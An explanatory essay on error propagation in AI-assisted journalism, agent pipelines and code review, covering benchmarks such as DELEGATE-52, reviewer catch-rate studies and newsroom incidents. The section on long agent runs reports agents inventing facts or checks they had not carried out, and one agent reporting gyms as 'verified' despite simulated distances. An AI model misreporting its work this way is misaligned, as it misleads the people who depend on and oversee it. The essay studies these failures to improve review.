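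Reporters mixed up paraphrases and quotations in their notes long before AI. A chatbot makes this mistake easier because it can return a paraphrase as a polished sentence in someone else's voice, while a reporter's own hurried notes rarely look like finished speech.

Publishers sometimes accidentally leave in text that shows a machine wrote a passage. In July 2026, Bristol Live, a British local news site, published a Facebook post that ended with an offer to write alternative headlines, and readers commented on the mistake. In May, a Telegraph article about Donald Trump introduced "two additional subheads" and explained their purpose. These slips are embarrassing but fairly harmless, and anyone can find them without a source document. A false quotation does more damage and shows no sign of where it came from.

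Ars Technica has since barred its reporters from using AI to generate, extract or summarise material that they then attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase. Reporters must therefore go back to the blog post, speech or recording when they write, so an error in an AI summary can no longer reach the text. The rule is stricter than necessary for exact quotations, since a computer search can show within seconds whether a sentence appears in a blog post. It makes more sense for paraphrases, because no search can show whether a paraphrase is fair.

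### When the work passes between companies

It is easier to lose track of where content came from when another company does part of the work. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list that included books that do not exist. A freelancer had made the list with an AI agent without telling his client, King Features, which supplies ready-made sections to newspapers. King Features passed the section on despite its strict policy against AI-generated content. The Sun-Times printed it without an editorial review and did not tell readers that it came from outside the paper.

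The freelancer knew that AI had written the list, King Features knew that a freelancer had supplied it, and readers knew neither. Anyone at any stage could have found the error by searching for one of the false titles. But each company had a reason to think that checking was someone else's job, and the policy against AI may have made King Features less likely to check. A streaming service is in much the same position as the Sun-Times when it buys subtitles or effects shots from a supplier that hires freelancers.

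An error that gets past one newsroom can look more credible to the next, because editors may treat earlier publication as a reason to trust a writer. More than two dozen articles appeared in Canadian news outlets under the name Daniel Robson, who seems to have been an AI-generated persona. Les Perreaux, editor of the magazine Policy Options, said he had accepted a piece partly because other Canadian outlets had already published the author. He called this "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential".

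### Twenty edits without a review

These scandals show that errors can spread, but not how often they do. Microsoft researchers measured this for documents in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026). Their test, DELEGATE-52, has an AI model edit a document 20 times in a row with no review in between.

Judging an edited document normally requires an expert to produce the correct version for comparison. The researchers avoided this by using edits that a second instruction can reverse. One of their documents is the accounting ledger of a non-profit organisation. The model first splits the ledger into separate files by type of expense, and then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original. If s is the original, t the split version and ŝ the merged one, then

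t = forward edit of s
ŝ = backward edit of t
score = similarity of s and ŝ, from 0 to 1

The researchers ran ten of these round trips in a row, for a total of 20 edits. For each edit, the model started a new session with the current files and an instruction. Errors could carry over by the same mechanism as in the newsroom. If an earlier session had changed a figure in the ledger, the next one had no record of the change and treated the wrong figure as the organisation's own.

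The test covers 52 kinds of professional document, including program code, accounts, family trees, sheet music, recipes and subtitle files. The originals are real documents of a few thousand words at most. The model also receives a larger set of related files that it doesn't need, as an office worker might. Each kind of document has its own scoring program, because general measures of similarity missed many changes in meaning. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, while writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams makes no difference.

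Laban and colleagues tested 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, xAI and Moonshot. The table lists six of them with the average share of the document that survived.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
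| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The average loss was about 25% for the three best models and about 50% across all 19. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, but by the end Kimi was nearly 16 points ahead. A studio that compares tools on one edit and then uses its choice for twenty could easily pick the worse one.

Python code was the exception. The researchers call a model ready for a kind of document if at least 98% of the document survives all 20 edits. Python was the only field where most models reached that level, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, was ready in 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on code and other highly structured documents than on ordinary prose, such as recipes and fiction, so a script or a news feature is closer to the kind of document they handle less well. The Python score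 measures whether existing code survives editing, so a function that was wrong at the start can still score well if it comes through unchanged.

Several conditions changed the amount of damage:

- With GPT 5.4, about 91% of a document of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) survived 20 edits, but only 60% of a document of 10,000 tokens.
- Removing the irrelevant files raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%.
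- Extending the test to 100 edits brought GPT 5.4 below 60%. Most of the loss came early, but it never stopped.
- Giving four models tools to read files, write files and run code lowered their scores by 6 points on average, and GPT 5.4's by 3.

The tool result comes from a basic set-up, so it may not apply to commercial agents, which are more elaborate. An agent that changes one line and leaves the rest of the file alone should do less damage than a model that writes the whole document out again.

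The age of the models matters more. The strongest ones in the test date from early 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Scores on this test have risen quickly, from 14.7% preserved by a November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5% by GPT 5.4, from March 2026. The newest models would probably lose less than 25%, which is the figure for spring 2026. How much less is unknown, but a studio could measure it on its own documents because the researchers have published the test.

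### A few severe failures do most of the damage

Laban and colleagues looked at individual runs and found that most round trips did almost no harm, but then a single one would remove 10 to 30 points or more. They call a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure, and these failures account for about 80% of all the damage. The averages hide this pattern, making it look as if a document wears away a little with each edit.

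Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one critical failure in 38% of its runs, and these failures caused 86% of its total loss. Its average loss was 19.1 points per run, with about 16.5 from critical failures and fewer than 3 from small errors. The affected runs lost an average of roughly 43 points to critical failures. Someone who delegated 100 documents to Gemini at these rates would get back about 60 nearly perfect and about 40 seriously damaged, without being told which were which.

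Steps do not seem to fail independently, although the chain formula assumes they do. Gemini had a critical failure in 6.5% of first round trips. At that rate, ten independent round trips would produce at least one failure in 49% of runs (1 − 0.935¹⁰ ≈ 0.49), but the actual figure was 38%. For GPT 5.4, the formula gives 78%, and the actual figure was 55%. Failures seem to cluster in particular documents and kinds of edit. Tasks that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting, merging and sorting into categories, caused more trouble than local changes. The test also repeated edits, and a document that survived an edit once was probably more likely to survive it again. A team that multiplies success rates may therefore underestimate how often a long chain finishes without a critical failure.

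Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly altered it. A missing page is easy to notice at the end of a chain because the document is shorter and may stop making sense, but an altered sum in a ledger is as hard to notice as "fifty" in a transcript. Better models make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may be harder to see in the last output, which is the only output checked under the third view.

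In some respects the test is harsher than ordinary work. Few editors would let a machine reorganise a document 20 times without looking at it, and most offices keep earlier versions that someone can restore. But someone has to notice the damage before they can restore an old version. The researchers could measure the damage because each pair of edits should have returned the document to its original state. Real edits are supposed to change the document, so nobody can run the same comparison on them.

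### Pictures

Laban and colleagues also ran a small version of the test on pictures, with six sets of images and nine image models. The best models preserved 28% to 30% after 20 edits. After two edits, no model preserved more than about 63%, which is less than the best text models preserved after 20. The researchers present the experiment as a proof of concept, and six sets of images are too few for precise figures. But the gap between text and pictures is so large that a bigger sample would probably not close it.

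In May 2025, the Norwegian local newspaper Smaalenenes Avis used AI to correct a strong red tint in a photograph of two politicians at a dinner. The tool also changed their faces and details in the background. The editor apologised and removed the picture. Colour correction with ordinary software is one of the safest steps to delegate, because moving a colour slider can't change the shape of a face. An image model may regenerate the whole picture, so a request to correct the colour can change any part of it.

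For film, the answer probably depends largely on this difference. A matte, the mask that cuts an actor out of a shot, leaves the original footage unchanged, so the artist can throw away a bad one and make another. A generated repaint replaces every pixel, and the next repaint starts from the result, including any errors. Editing only a marked area, as the *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* team did, limits the damage. Keeping approved material on a separate layer and going back to it for each new edit would stop most of the losses that the image test measured.

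### Where long agent runs go wrong

In DELEGATE-52, a person chooses every edit. AI agents also choose their own next steps, which gives an early mistake more ways to spread. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by systems of cooperating AI agents, mostly on questions that required searching the web, reading files or running code. For each run, they looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure and the point where the failure became visible.

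In the 88 runs where the timing could be measured, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through, or around step 9 of a 50-step run. The visible failure came a median of two-thirds of the run later. The paper also cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs, which also found that errors occurred early and symptoms appeared late.

In 42% of the runs, the fault was a bad decision by an agent that had the information to make a good one. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or a check it had not carried out. Another 11% began with an observation that an agent misread or ignored. Invented facts usually surfaced within about five steps, while misread observations lasted a median of 8.5. In some runs, a managing agent introduced the error by giving its team a garbled version of the question or a different question altogether. The team could then work carefully and still fail,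 much as Berlingske's tool wrote a fluent summary of an article it did not have.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those 68 runs, no agent acted on this evidence, and usually none mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the problem but carried on. For example, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

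An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but this rarely helped, and no response removed the error completely. Typically the agents made a new plan but kept the false belief that had spoiled the old one, like a reporter who rewrites a paragraph but keeps its false quotation.

Wang and colleagues also found that a loss of provenance had misled other researchers. In 26 of the 58 runs in one public collection, the AI provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's labellers blamed 21 of these failures on other agents, usually the one that browsed the web. This result is among the firmest in the study because it came from a simple text search.

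The other figures are less certain because a separate copy of Claude did the annotation, reading each run and filling in a form with 38 fields. The researchers have no figures on how often a human annotator would agree, but they did compare the results with older human labels that mark the decisive mistake in each of the 88 runs. Claude's choice was within one step of the human one in 59% of runs. It came earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. Earlier choices are expected, since Claude was looking for the first fault rather than the decisive one. I would still expect a human check to change some of the percentages.

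The choice of runs matters more than the annotation, because all 95 had failed. If an agent notices a mistake and repairs it, the run may well succeed, and it would then not be in the sample. The 88% therefore shows that failed runs usually contained a warning, not how often agents ignore warnings in general. A checker who read the whole record could have stopped many of these runs. One who saw only the final answer would have had much less to go on, which is a reason to place some reviews earlier.

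For each of the 95 runs, Claude also judged which safeguard would have dealt with the fault most directly. The most common answer, in 20 runs, was a record of where each stored fact came from. Most of those 20 involved invented information, which a rule against storing unsourced claims would have blocked. Nobody has rerun the agents with such a rule, so its effect is unknown.

### What would settle it for film and animation

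None of these measurements covers moving pictures or a production with several departments. Text and single images suggest what to expect, but in film, unlike in documents, many faults become more visible as a shot nears completion. A hard edge in a matte shows up once the new background is in place, and a gap in a cleaned-up line can let colour spill out of a character's sleeve. A late check may be enough for these faults. A scar on the wrong cheek in the design drawings is more dangerous, because every later artist will copy it and comparing the shots with each other won't reveal the mistake.

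A studio could test this by taking a sequence it has already finished correctly and inserting known kinds of errors at known steps, such as a wrong detail in a design drawing, a missing finger in a key pose, a bad matte, or a misheard line in the subtitles. One crew would check the output of every AI step, and another would check only the finished shots. For each error, the studio would record the step at which a crew caught it, how many later steps the crew had to redo, and whether the error reached the final file.

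The experiment would need separate results for each kind of fault and a fairly large sample. If reviewers found 32 of 40 planted matte errors, the catch rate would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 12 points. That is precise enough to distinguish faults that nearly always show up at the end from faults that rarely do. A studio could collect weaker evidence without an experiment by logging which step caused the problem each time a director sends back a shot.

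Subtitle translators often work from a single English master file, so a misheard line in that file can reach every language. Comparing the translations with one another won't reveal the error, so someone has to check at least one of them against the soundtrack.

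## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

In all three views, a person accepts or rejects the work at the end, so how much faulty work reaches the audience depends on both the reviewer's catch rate, d, and the AI's success rate, q.

### What a missed error does to the arithmetic

Suppose a reviewer accepts every sound output, rejects a share d of the faulty ones, and has the AI try again after each rejection. On any attempt, the reviewer accepts a sound output with probability q and a faulty one with probability (1 − q)(1 − d). The share of released work that is faulty is then

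faulty share = (1 − q)(1 − d) / (q + (1 − q)(1 − d))

The chain that transcribed the interview, chose quotations and drafted the story had a success rate of 0.2565, so it produces almost three faulty drafts for each sound one. If the reviewer catches 90% of faulty drafts, the chance of accepting a faulty draft on any attempt is 0.7435 × 0.1 ≈ 0.074. About 22% of released stories would then contain an error, since 0.074 / (0.2565 + 0.074) ≈ 0.22. The share is this high because each faulty draft is another chance for the reviewer to miss an error. At a catch rate of 99% it falls to about 3%, and getting it below 1% would take a catch rate of about 99.7%.

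The next table adds the reviewer's time, at 4 minutes for each draft.

| Catch rate | Drafts read per accepted story | Reviewer's time per story | Share of released stories with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.9 | 15.6 minutes | 0% |
| 99% | 3.8 | 15.2 minutes | 3% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 12.1 minutes | 22% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 6.4 minutes | 59% |
| 0% | 1.0 | 4.0 minutes | 74% |

A reviewer who misses half the faulty drafts takes 6.4 minutes per story instead of 15.6, and a manager who tracks only time would mistake that for an improvement. The real difference is probably larger, because a careless reviewer also spends less than 4 minutes on each draft.

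A more reliable tool leaves fewer faults for the reviewer to catch. If 90% of the tool's work is free of faults (q = 0.9), a reviewer who catches 90% of faults releases faulty work about 1% of the time, and one who catches half does so about 5% of the time. The formula gives a misspelt street name and an invented interview equal weight, so a newsroom would want a separate figure for each kind of error.

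### Newsroom errors that got past a reviewer

McClatchy, an American newspaper company, has a tool called the Content Scaling Agent that rewrites its reporters' stories for different audiences. The company tells its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". In April 2026 the company's Sacramento Bee used it for an article about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different women, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). The reporters who wrote the original story had reviewed the new version, as company policy requires, but missed the mistake.

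Few reviewers could be better qualified than these reporters, but their knowledge may have made the error harder to spot. If each detail in the sentence came from their own reporting, nothing in it would have looked unfamiliar. The error was in which woman had experienced what, and finding it meant going back to the notes on each one. CJR adds that the tool created this checking work, since the reporters would never have introduced the error themselves.

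Greg Farmer, McClatchy's executive vice president of local news, gave a different account. He said the journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. The paper removed the line without publishing a correction. In both accounts, the reviewers approved a sentence on a very sensitive subject, and an editor soon removed it.

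In a test that began in November 2022, the technology site CNET published 77 short articles on personal finance. Editors wrote the outlines, had an AI tool draft the text, and then expanded and edited the drafts. After critics found factual errors in one article, CNET audited all 77 and corrected 41 of them (53%), as Tobitt recounts. A small number needed substantial correction; others had faults such as transposed numbers or incomplete company names.

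That 53% is the share of released work with an error, which is what the formula gives. We can't calculate the editors' catch rate from it because nobody reported how many errors they had fixed before publication. CNET also didn't say how many corrections a similar audit of its human-written articles would have produced. AI drafts have improved a lot since 2022, so the figure is weak evidence about today's tools.

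Two more sites published leftover chatbot text in 2026, as Bristol Live and the Telegraph did. In July, Marie Claire Australia published an article about the new film of *The Odyssey* that included a chatbot's comment comparing two ways to describe a villain: "this version feels a little tighter and more magazine-style". A Space Daily article opened with a chatbot's statement that it now had all the verified sources it needed.

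Anyone who read these texts at normal speed would probably have noticed the odd paragraph. Most likely, nobody read the final version after the last paste, so nobody would have caught any other errors either. Other articles may also have been published unread, without a leftover sentence to reveal it. Marie Claire Australia's publisher said its reporter had used AI to refine the wording and had broken no policy. If so, the policy covered which tools a reporter could use but did not ensure that someone read the finished page.

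### Confident reviewers who miss the defect

Even reviewers who read the work can miss many errors, partly because of automation bias. People watch a machine less closely when it has usually been right, and busy people are more likely to accept its answer than to look for independent evidence.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people oversee an AI coding agent. They asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks each. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed an automatic check because of a mistake, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, its code passed the check but contained a mistake, which the researchers call a *silent defect*. They had warned participants that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

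Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 cases, so they had not simply skipped the review.

Many of those checks could not have exposed the fault. One task was to work out a club member's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither the example supplied with the task nor a test with a cancelled charge revealed this. A test with, say, a $20 charge and a $20 refund would have revealed it, because the balance should be zero.

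Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident, which is a problem for anyone who delegates work they couldn't do themselves.

The 39% catch rate can't be assumed to apply to an editor or an animation director. Participants caught between 8% and 75% of the defects depending on the task, and some said they had made less effort because nothing was at stake. Catch rates depend on the reviewer and the kind of error, so a studio would need to measure its own.

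### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect* and have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening. A screener who has seen fifty harmless bags expects the next one to be harmless too, and needs stronger evidence to call it dangerous.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, first reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When one picture in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

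The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app whose users label medical images in contests for small cash prizes. One image in three was a test item with a known answer, and the app told users whether they had labeled it correctly. The researchers varied how many of these test items showed cancerous cells, but kept the share at 20% among the images that needed labels.

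When 20% of the test items were cancerous, the same share as in the other images, individual users missed about 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 10 to 15% of the healthy ones. When half the test items were cancerous, users missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. The images that needed labels were the same in both versions, so the difference came from what users had learned to expect.

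App users looking at cells are less like editors reading news copy than like an inspector checking hundreds of AI-generated in-betweens for the few bad ones, but an experienced inspector also knows the character and can see the neighbouring frames.

The prevalence effect could reduce the benefit of better AI. In an invented example, a tool's success rate rises from 0.8 to 0.95, so reviewers meet a fault in one output out of twenty instead of one in five. If they catch 80% of faults throughout, the faulty share of released work falls from 4.8% to 1.0%. If their catch rate drops to 50% because faults are rarer, the faulty share falls only to 2.6%. The released work still improves, but by less than a team would expect if it assumed its reviewers still caught 80% of faults.

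Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of the same pattern over a much shorter period. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only twelve people were in the first situation and six in the second, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### Code review when the volume doubles

Software has the best records of what reviewers do, because the systems that handle pull requests log every approval and comment. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each of them merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

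The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the surge | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
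| human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment may only mean that the reviewer read the code and found nothing wrong. But if reviewers had read just as carefully while the number of changes doubled, they should have commented more, unless the code had become much better.

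Reviewers do not seem to have been especially lenient towards AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same developer in the same month, controlling for size. The AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The volume of work seems to explain the thinner reviews better than trust in AI does.

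*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of code review from what programmers write online. The researchers used a language model to label the claims in 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, sampled from 38,709, then arranged the claims by hand into a theory with 67 links between causes and effects. According to the theory, a heavier load makes reviewers skim and polished code lowers their guard, while scepticism makes them read more closely. Code from an agent is also harder to judge because no author can explain why it was written that way. Shallow reviews then give reviewers less practice, which adds to the loss of skill that comes from delegating the work itself.

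These are opinions, and people who post about AI and code review are more likely than most to be early adopters or to have something to sell. Agarwal and colleagues present the theory as one for others to test, but it fits the other evidence. Participants in Dissanayake's experiment were reviewing code that looked fine and passed its check, and the company's reviewers were skimming, or at least commenting less, under a doubled load.

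Other data are more encouraging about how much code people review. Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents in public projects had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use. The typical rate for those with detectable AI use was 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for much of it.

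The answer can also depend on who counts as a reviewer. In the data that Agarwal and colleagues collected, the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of human-written ones were examined only by their author. People therefore review AI code more often than human code if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if that developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author seems safer for estimating a catch rate, because a developer who misread the task when instructing the agent is likely to misread it again when checking the result.

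### Do reverts measure quality?

Developers can undo a merged change that causes trouble by submitting another pull request, called a *revert*. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. That could mean the thinner human reviews did no harm, perhaps because automated reviews caught the errors or because the old reviews had not been catching many.

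The share of pull requests that are reverted is a weak measure of quality, though, because it can fall while the number of failures rises. The researchers estimate that at the levels of AI use in April 2026, each developer was producing 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts, so the share went down even though the team had more bad changes to undo. Users notice how often the software breaks, however many changes went well in between.

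Developers also undo a faulty change only if someone notices the fault and undoing the change is easier than fixing it. A week later, when other code depends on the change, a developer will often write a repair instead. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests in general, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next 7 or 14 days, though they counted only repairs by the same developer in the same project.

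The researchers note that counting reverts misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They conclude that the data are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but cannot rule out slower damage.

Duplicate code does this slower kind of damage. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) compared each new function in 617 pull requests from one popular Python project with every function already in the project, and scored each pull request by its closest match. The average score was 0.29 for AI agents and 0.15 for people, so the agents were much more likely to duplicate existing code. A duplicate function works on the day of release, so nobody reverts it. It causes trouble later, when a developer fixes a bug in the original without knowing about the copy.

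The same researchers used a program to classify the emotions in review comments on a larger set of Python pull requests. Comments on AI-written code were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry or disgusted, than comments on human-written code. Huang and colleagues suspect that reviewers are less watchful when code looks right, so they don't look for duplicates. But reviewers may instead see little point in being angry with a machine, or the program, which was trained on general English, may have misread technical remarks. The study didn't check whether reviewers had noticed the duplicates, but it does show that calm review comments are not evidence of clean code.

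Most figures on how many faults reviewers have to find come from companies with an interest in the answer. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports that CodeRabbit, which makes an automated code reviewer, found 10.83 possible problems per AI-assisted pull request and 6.45 per human-written one. An automated tool's findings include false alarms, but if the ratio is roughly right, a reviewer who catches the same share of problems in both would let through about 1.7 times as many per AI-assisted pull request.

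A software team that wants to know whether its reviews work could trace each incident to the change that caused it, then look up who reviewed that change and whether they commented. Newsrooms could do the same with corrections. This takes more effort than counting reverts, but it would connect errors to the reviews that missed them.

### Raising the catch rate

The best-supported practice is to check the work against its source or requirements instead of reading it to see whether it makes sense. In 40 of the 71 cases with a silent defect, Dissanayake's participants tested something the task specifically required, and they fixed the defect in 26 of them (65%). In the other 31 cases, they did only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code, or no extra check, and they fixed two defects (6%). The people who chose targeted checks may simply have been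 better programmers, so the checks may not explain the whole difference. Reviewers also need to understand what a check shows, since in five cases participants produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

Editors can edit a text heavily without making this kind of check. Science magazine published an article by someone who impersonated the science journalist Caroline Williams and apparently used AI to write it. The real Williams later saw the original draft, called it "dry, clunky and badly written" and said several rounds of editing had made it publishable. But two of the quotations had already appeared in other writers' stories. The magazine found out about the impostor three months after publication, from Williams's own warnings online.

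The source for an in-between is the key poses and the character's design drawings. AI comments can help a reviewer decide where to look, and 79% of the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) use AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. But the reviewer still has to compare the work with its source.

The evidence for smaller batches is weaker. Agarwal and colleagues cite older research in which the size of a change affected the reviewer's load and how well defects were detected, and practitioners say the same about AI code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines as written comments became rarer. But the number of pull requests also grew, so it's unclear from the data which increase mattered more. Time per item probably matters too. Dissanayake's participants spent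 an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time went into making the fix.

If AI triples a team's output, its reviewers will have three times as much to review, even if the work arrives in small batches. But small batches make rejecting work less expensive. Sending back one shot costs an animation studio less than sending back a finished sequence, so the director has less reason to let a doubtful shot pass. A studio that wants careful reviews would also have to limit how many items each reviewer gets in a day.

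In the DiagnosUs experiment, users missed fewer cancerous cells when more of the test items were cancerous, which supports planting errors for reviewers to find. The test items worked as planted errors because users couldn't tell them from the rest until the app gave the answer. A newsroom could add drafts containing a known false quotation to an editor's queue and tell the editor afterwards whether they had caught it.

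Giving reviewers feedback may matter as much as planting defects for them to find. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake's participants saw how their code had performed. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of the checks addressed what the task required. They had also had more practice by then, so feedback may explain only some of the gain.

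Planted errors add to reviewers' work. DiagnosUs showed one test item for every two real ones, and a studio that did the same would increase its reviewers' work by half. Reviewers who expect many faults will also reject more work that has none. A studio would need to list every planted error and remove them all before release, since one that escapes is as damaging as a real error. To measure performance, Epping and colleagues recommend a separate set of test items in which faults are as rare as in the real work. Otherwise a team would measure how well its reviewers do when errors are common and mistake that for their usual catch rate.

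In theory, adding a second reviewer seems to be the most powerful remedy. If two reviewers each catch 90% of faulty drafts, make their misses independently, and can each reject a draft alone, together they catch 99%. In the chain at the start of this section, the second reviewer would reduce the faulty share from 22% to 3%.

The cell-labelling data show that reviewers often miss the same things. In the version of the field experiment with 20% cancerous test items and yes-or-no answers, the researchers followed the majority of nine people's judgments on each picture. If individuals miss 35 to 40% of cancerous cells and their errors are independent, a majority of nine should miss 17 to 27%. The majority actually missed 28%, because some cells are hard for everyone and everyone had learned to expect healthy ones. In the laboratory data, where students missed slightly more than half of the rare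 cancerous cells, a majority of seven did worse than a typical individual, because most of the voters were wrong.

Groups did much better when people gave a probability instead of a yes or no. The researchers used the test items to estimate how much too low the answers were, then corrected each person's answers and the group's average. After these corrections, the groups missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of the healthy ones. An editorial team could similarly ask reviewers how sure they are about each quotation and send the doubtful ones for another check.

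A majority vote is also the wrong rule for catching rare faults, so any single reviewer should be able to stop the work. The review has to actually take place. In 2025, Wired removed a story by a writer called Margaux Blanchard after concluding that it was an AI fabrication. According to Tobitt, the magazine said first-time contributors should generally get a proper fact-check and an edit by a senior editor, and this story had received neither.

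The second reader will add most by working from a source the first one didn't use. Two editors who read the same smooth draft of the bridge story are both likely to accept "fifty weeks". If one of them first listens to the engineer's recording and notes down the figures, they will have "fifteen" to compare with the draft.

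## Can tests and AI reviewers do the checking?

If machines can do the checking, the third view leads to a pipeline with almost no people. Programmers call this a "lights-off" software factory, where AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision. Otherwise, a team can delegate only as much as its people have time to review. Some teams are already close to that limit. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell by almost half as the volume grew.

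A machine can check work in three ways.

| Kind of check | How it works | In the bridge story |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | A program applies a rule that someone wrote in advance | Request a route for a date during the closure and confirm that it avoids the bridge |
| Comparison with a source or specification | A program or an AI model compares the work with a reference | Compare the closure time in the draft with the recording |
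| Open-ended judgement | An AI reviewer reads the work and lists whatever looks wrong | Ask a model to find problems in the finished page |

The same AI model can do the comparison and the open-ended review, but for the comparison it has a reference that doesn't come from the work it is checking.

### Code that passes its tests

Teams can rerun a fixed test with almost no effort, but it checks only what someone thought to test. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, measured how much such tests can miss. It used a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, in which tests decide whether each AI-written patch, or proposed fix, solves its problem. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what wrote them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that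 the projects had already merged.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by that figure. If they accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate was 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which better tests might have caught. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

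The tests rarely made the opposite mistake of rejecting a valid fix. Maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 problems, and found that this had happened for only one problem. On this benchmark, failing the tests was strong evidence against a patch, much stronger than passing them was in its favour. However, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because they were written to confirm one particular change.

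METR's result applies to first attempts by models released up to late 2025. The models had no chance to revise their patches after a maintainer's comments, which human contributors normally do. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use.

A team can turn some of a maintainer's objections into checks. Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, describes in *Introducing FrontierCode* a benchmark of 150 tasks that tests whether a patch is good enough to merge. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark combines tests with criteria that maintainers wrote for each task, including whether a patch follows the project's conventions. Cognition reports 40 hours of work per task. That much work could be worthwhile for criteria a team will apply to thousands of changes, but it is hard to justify for a single change.

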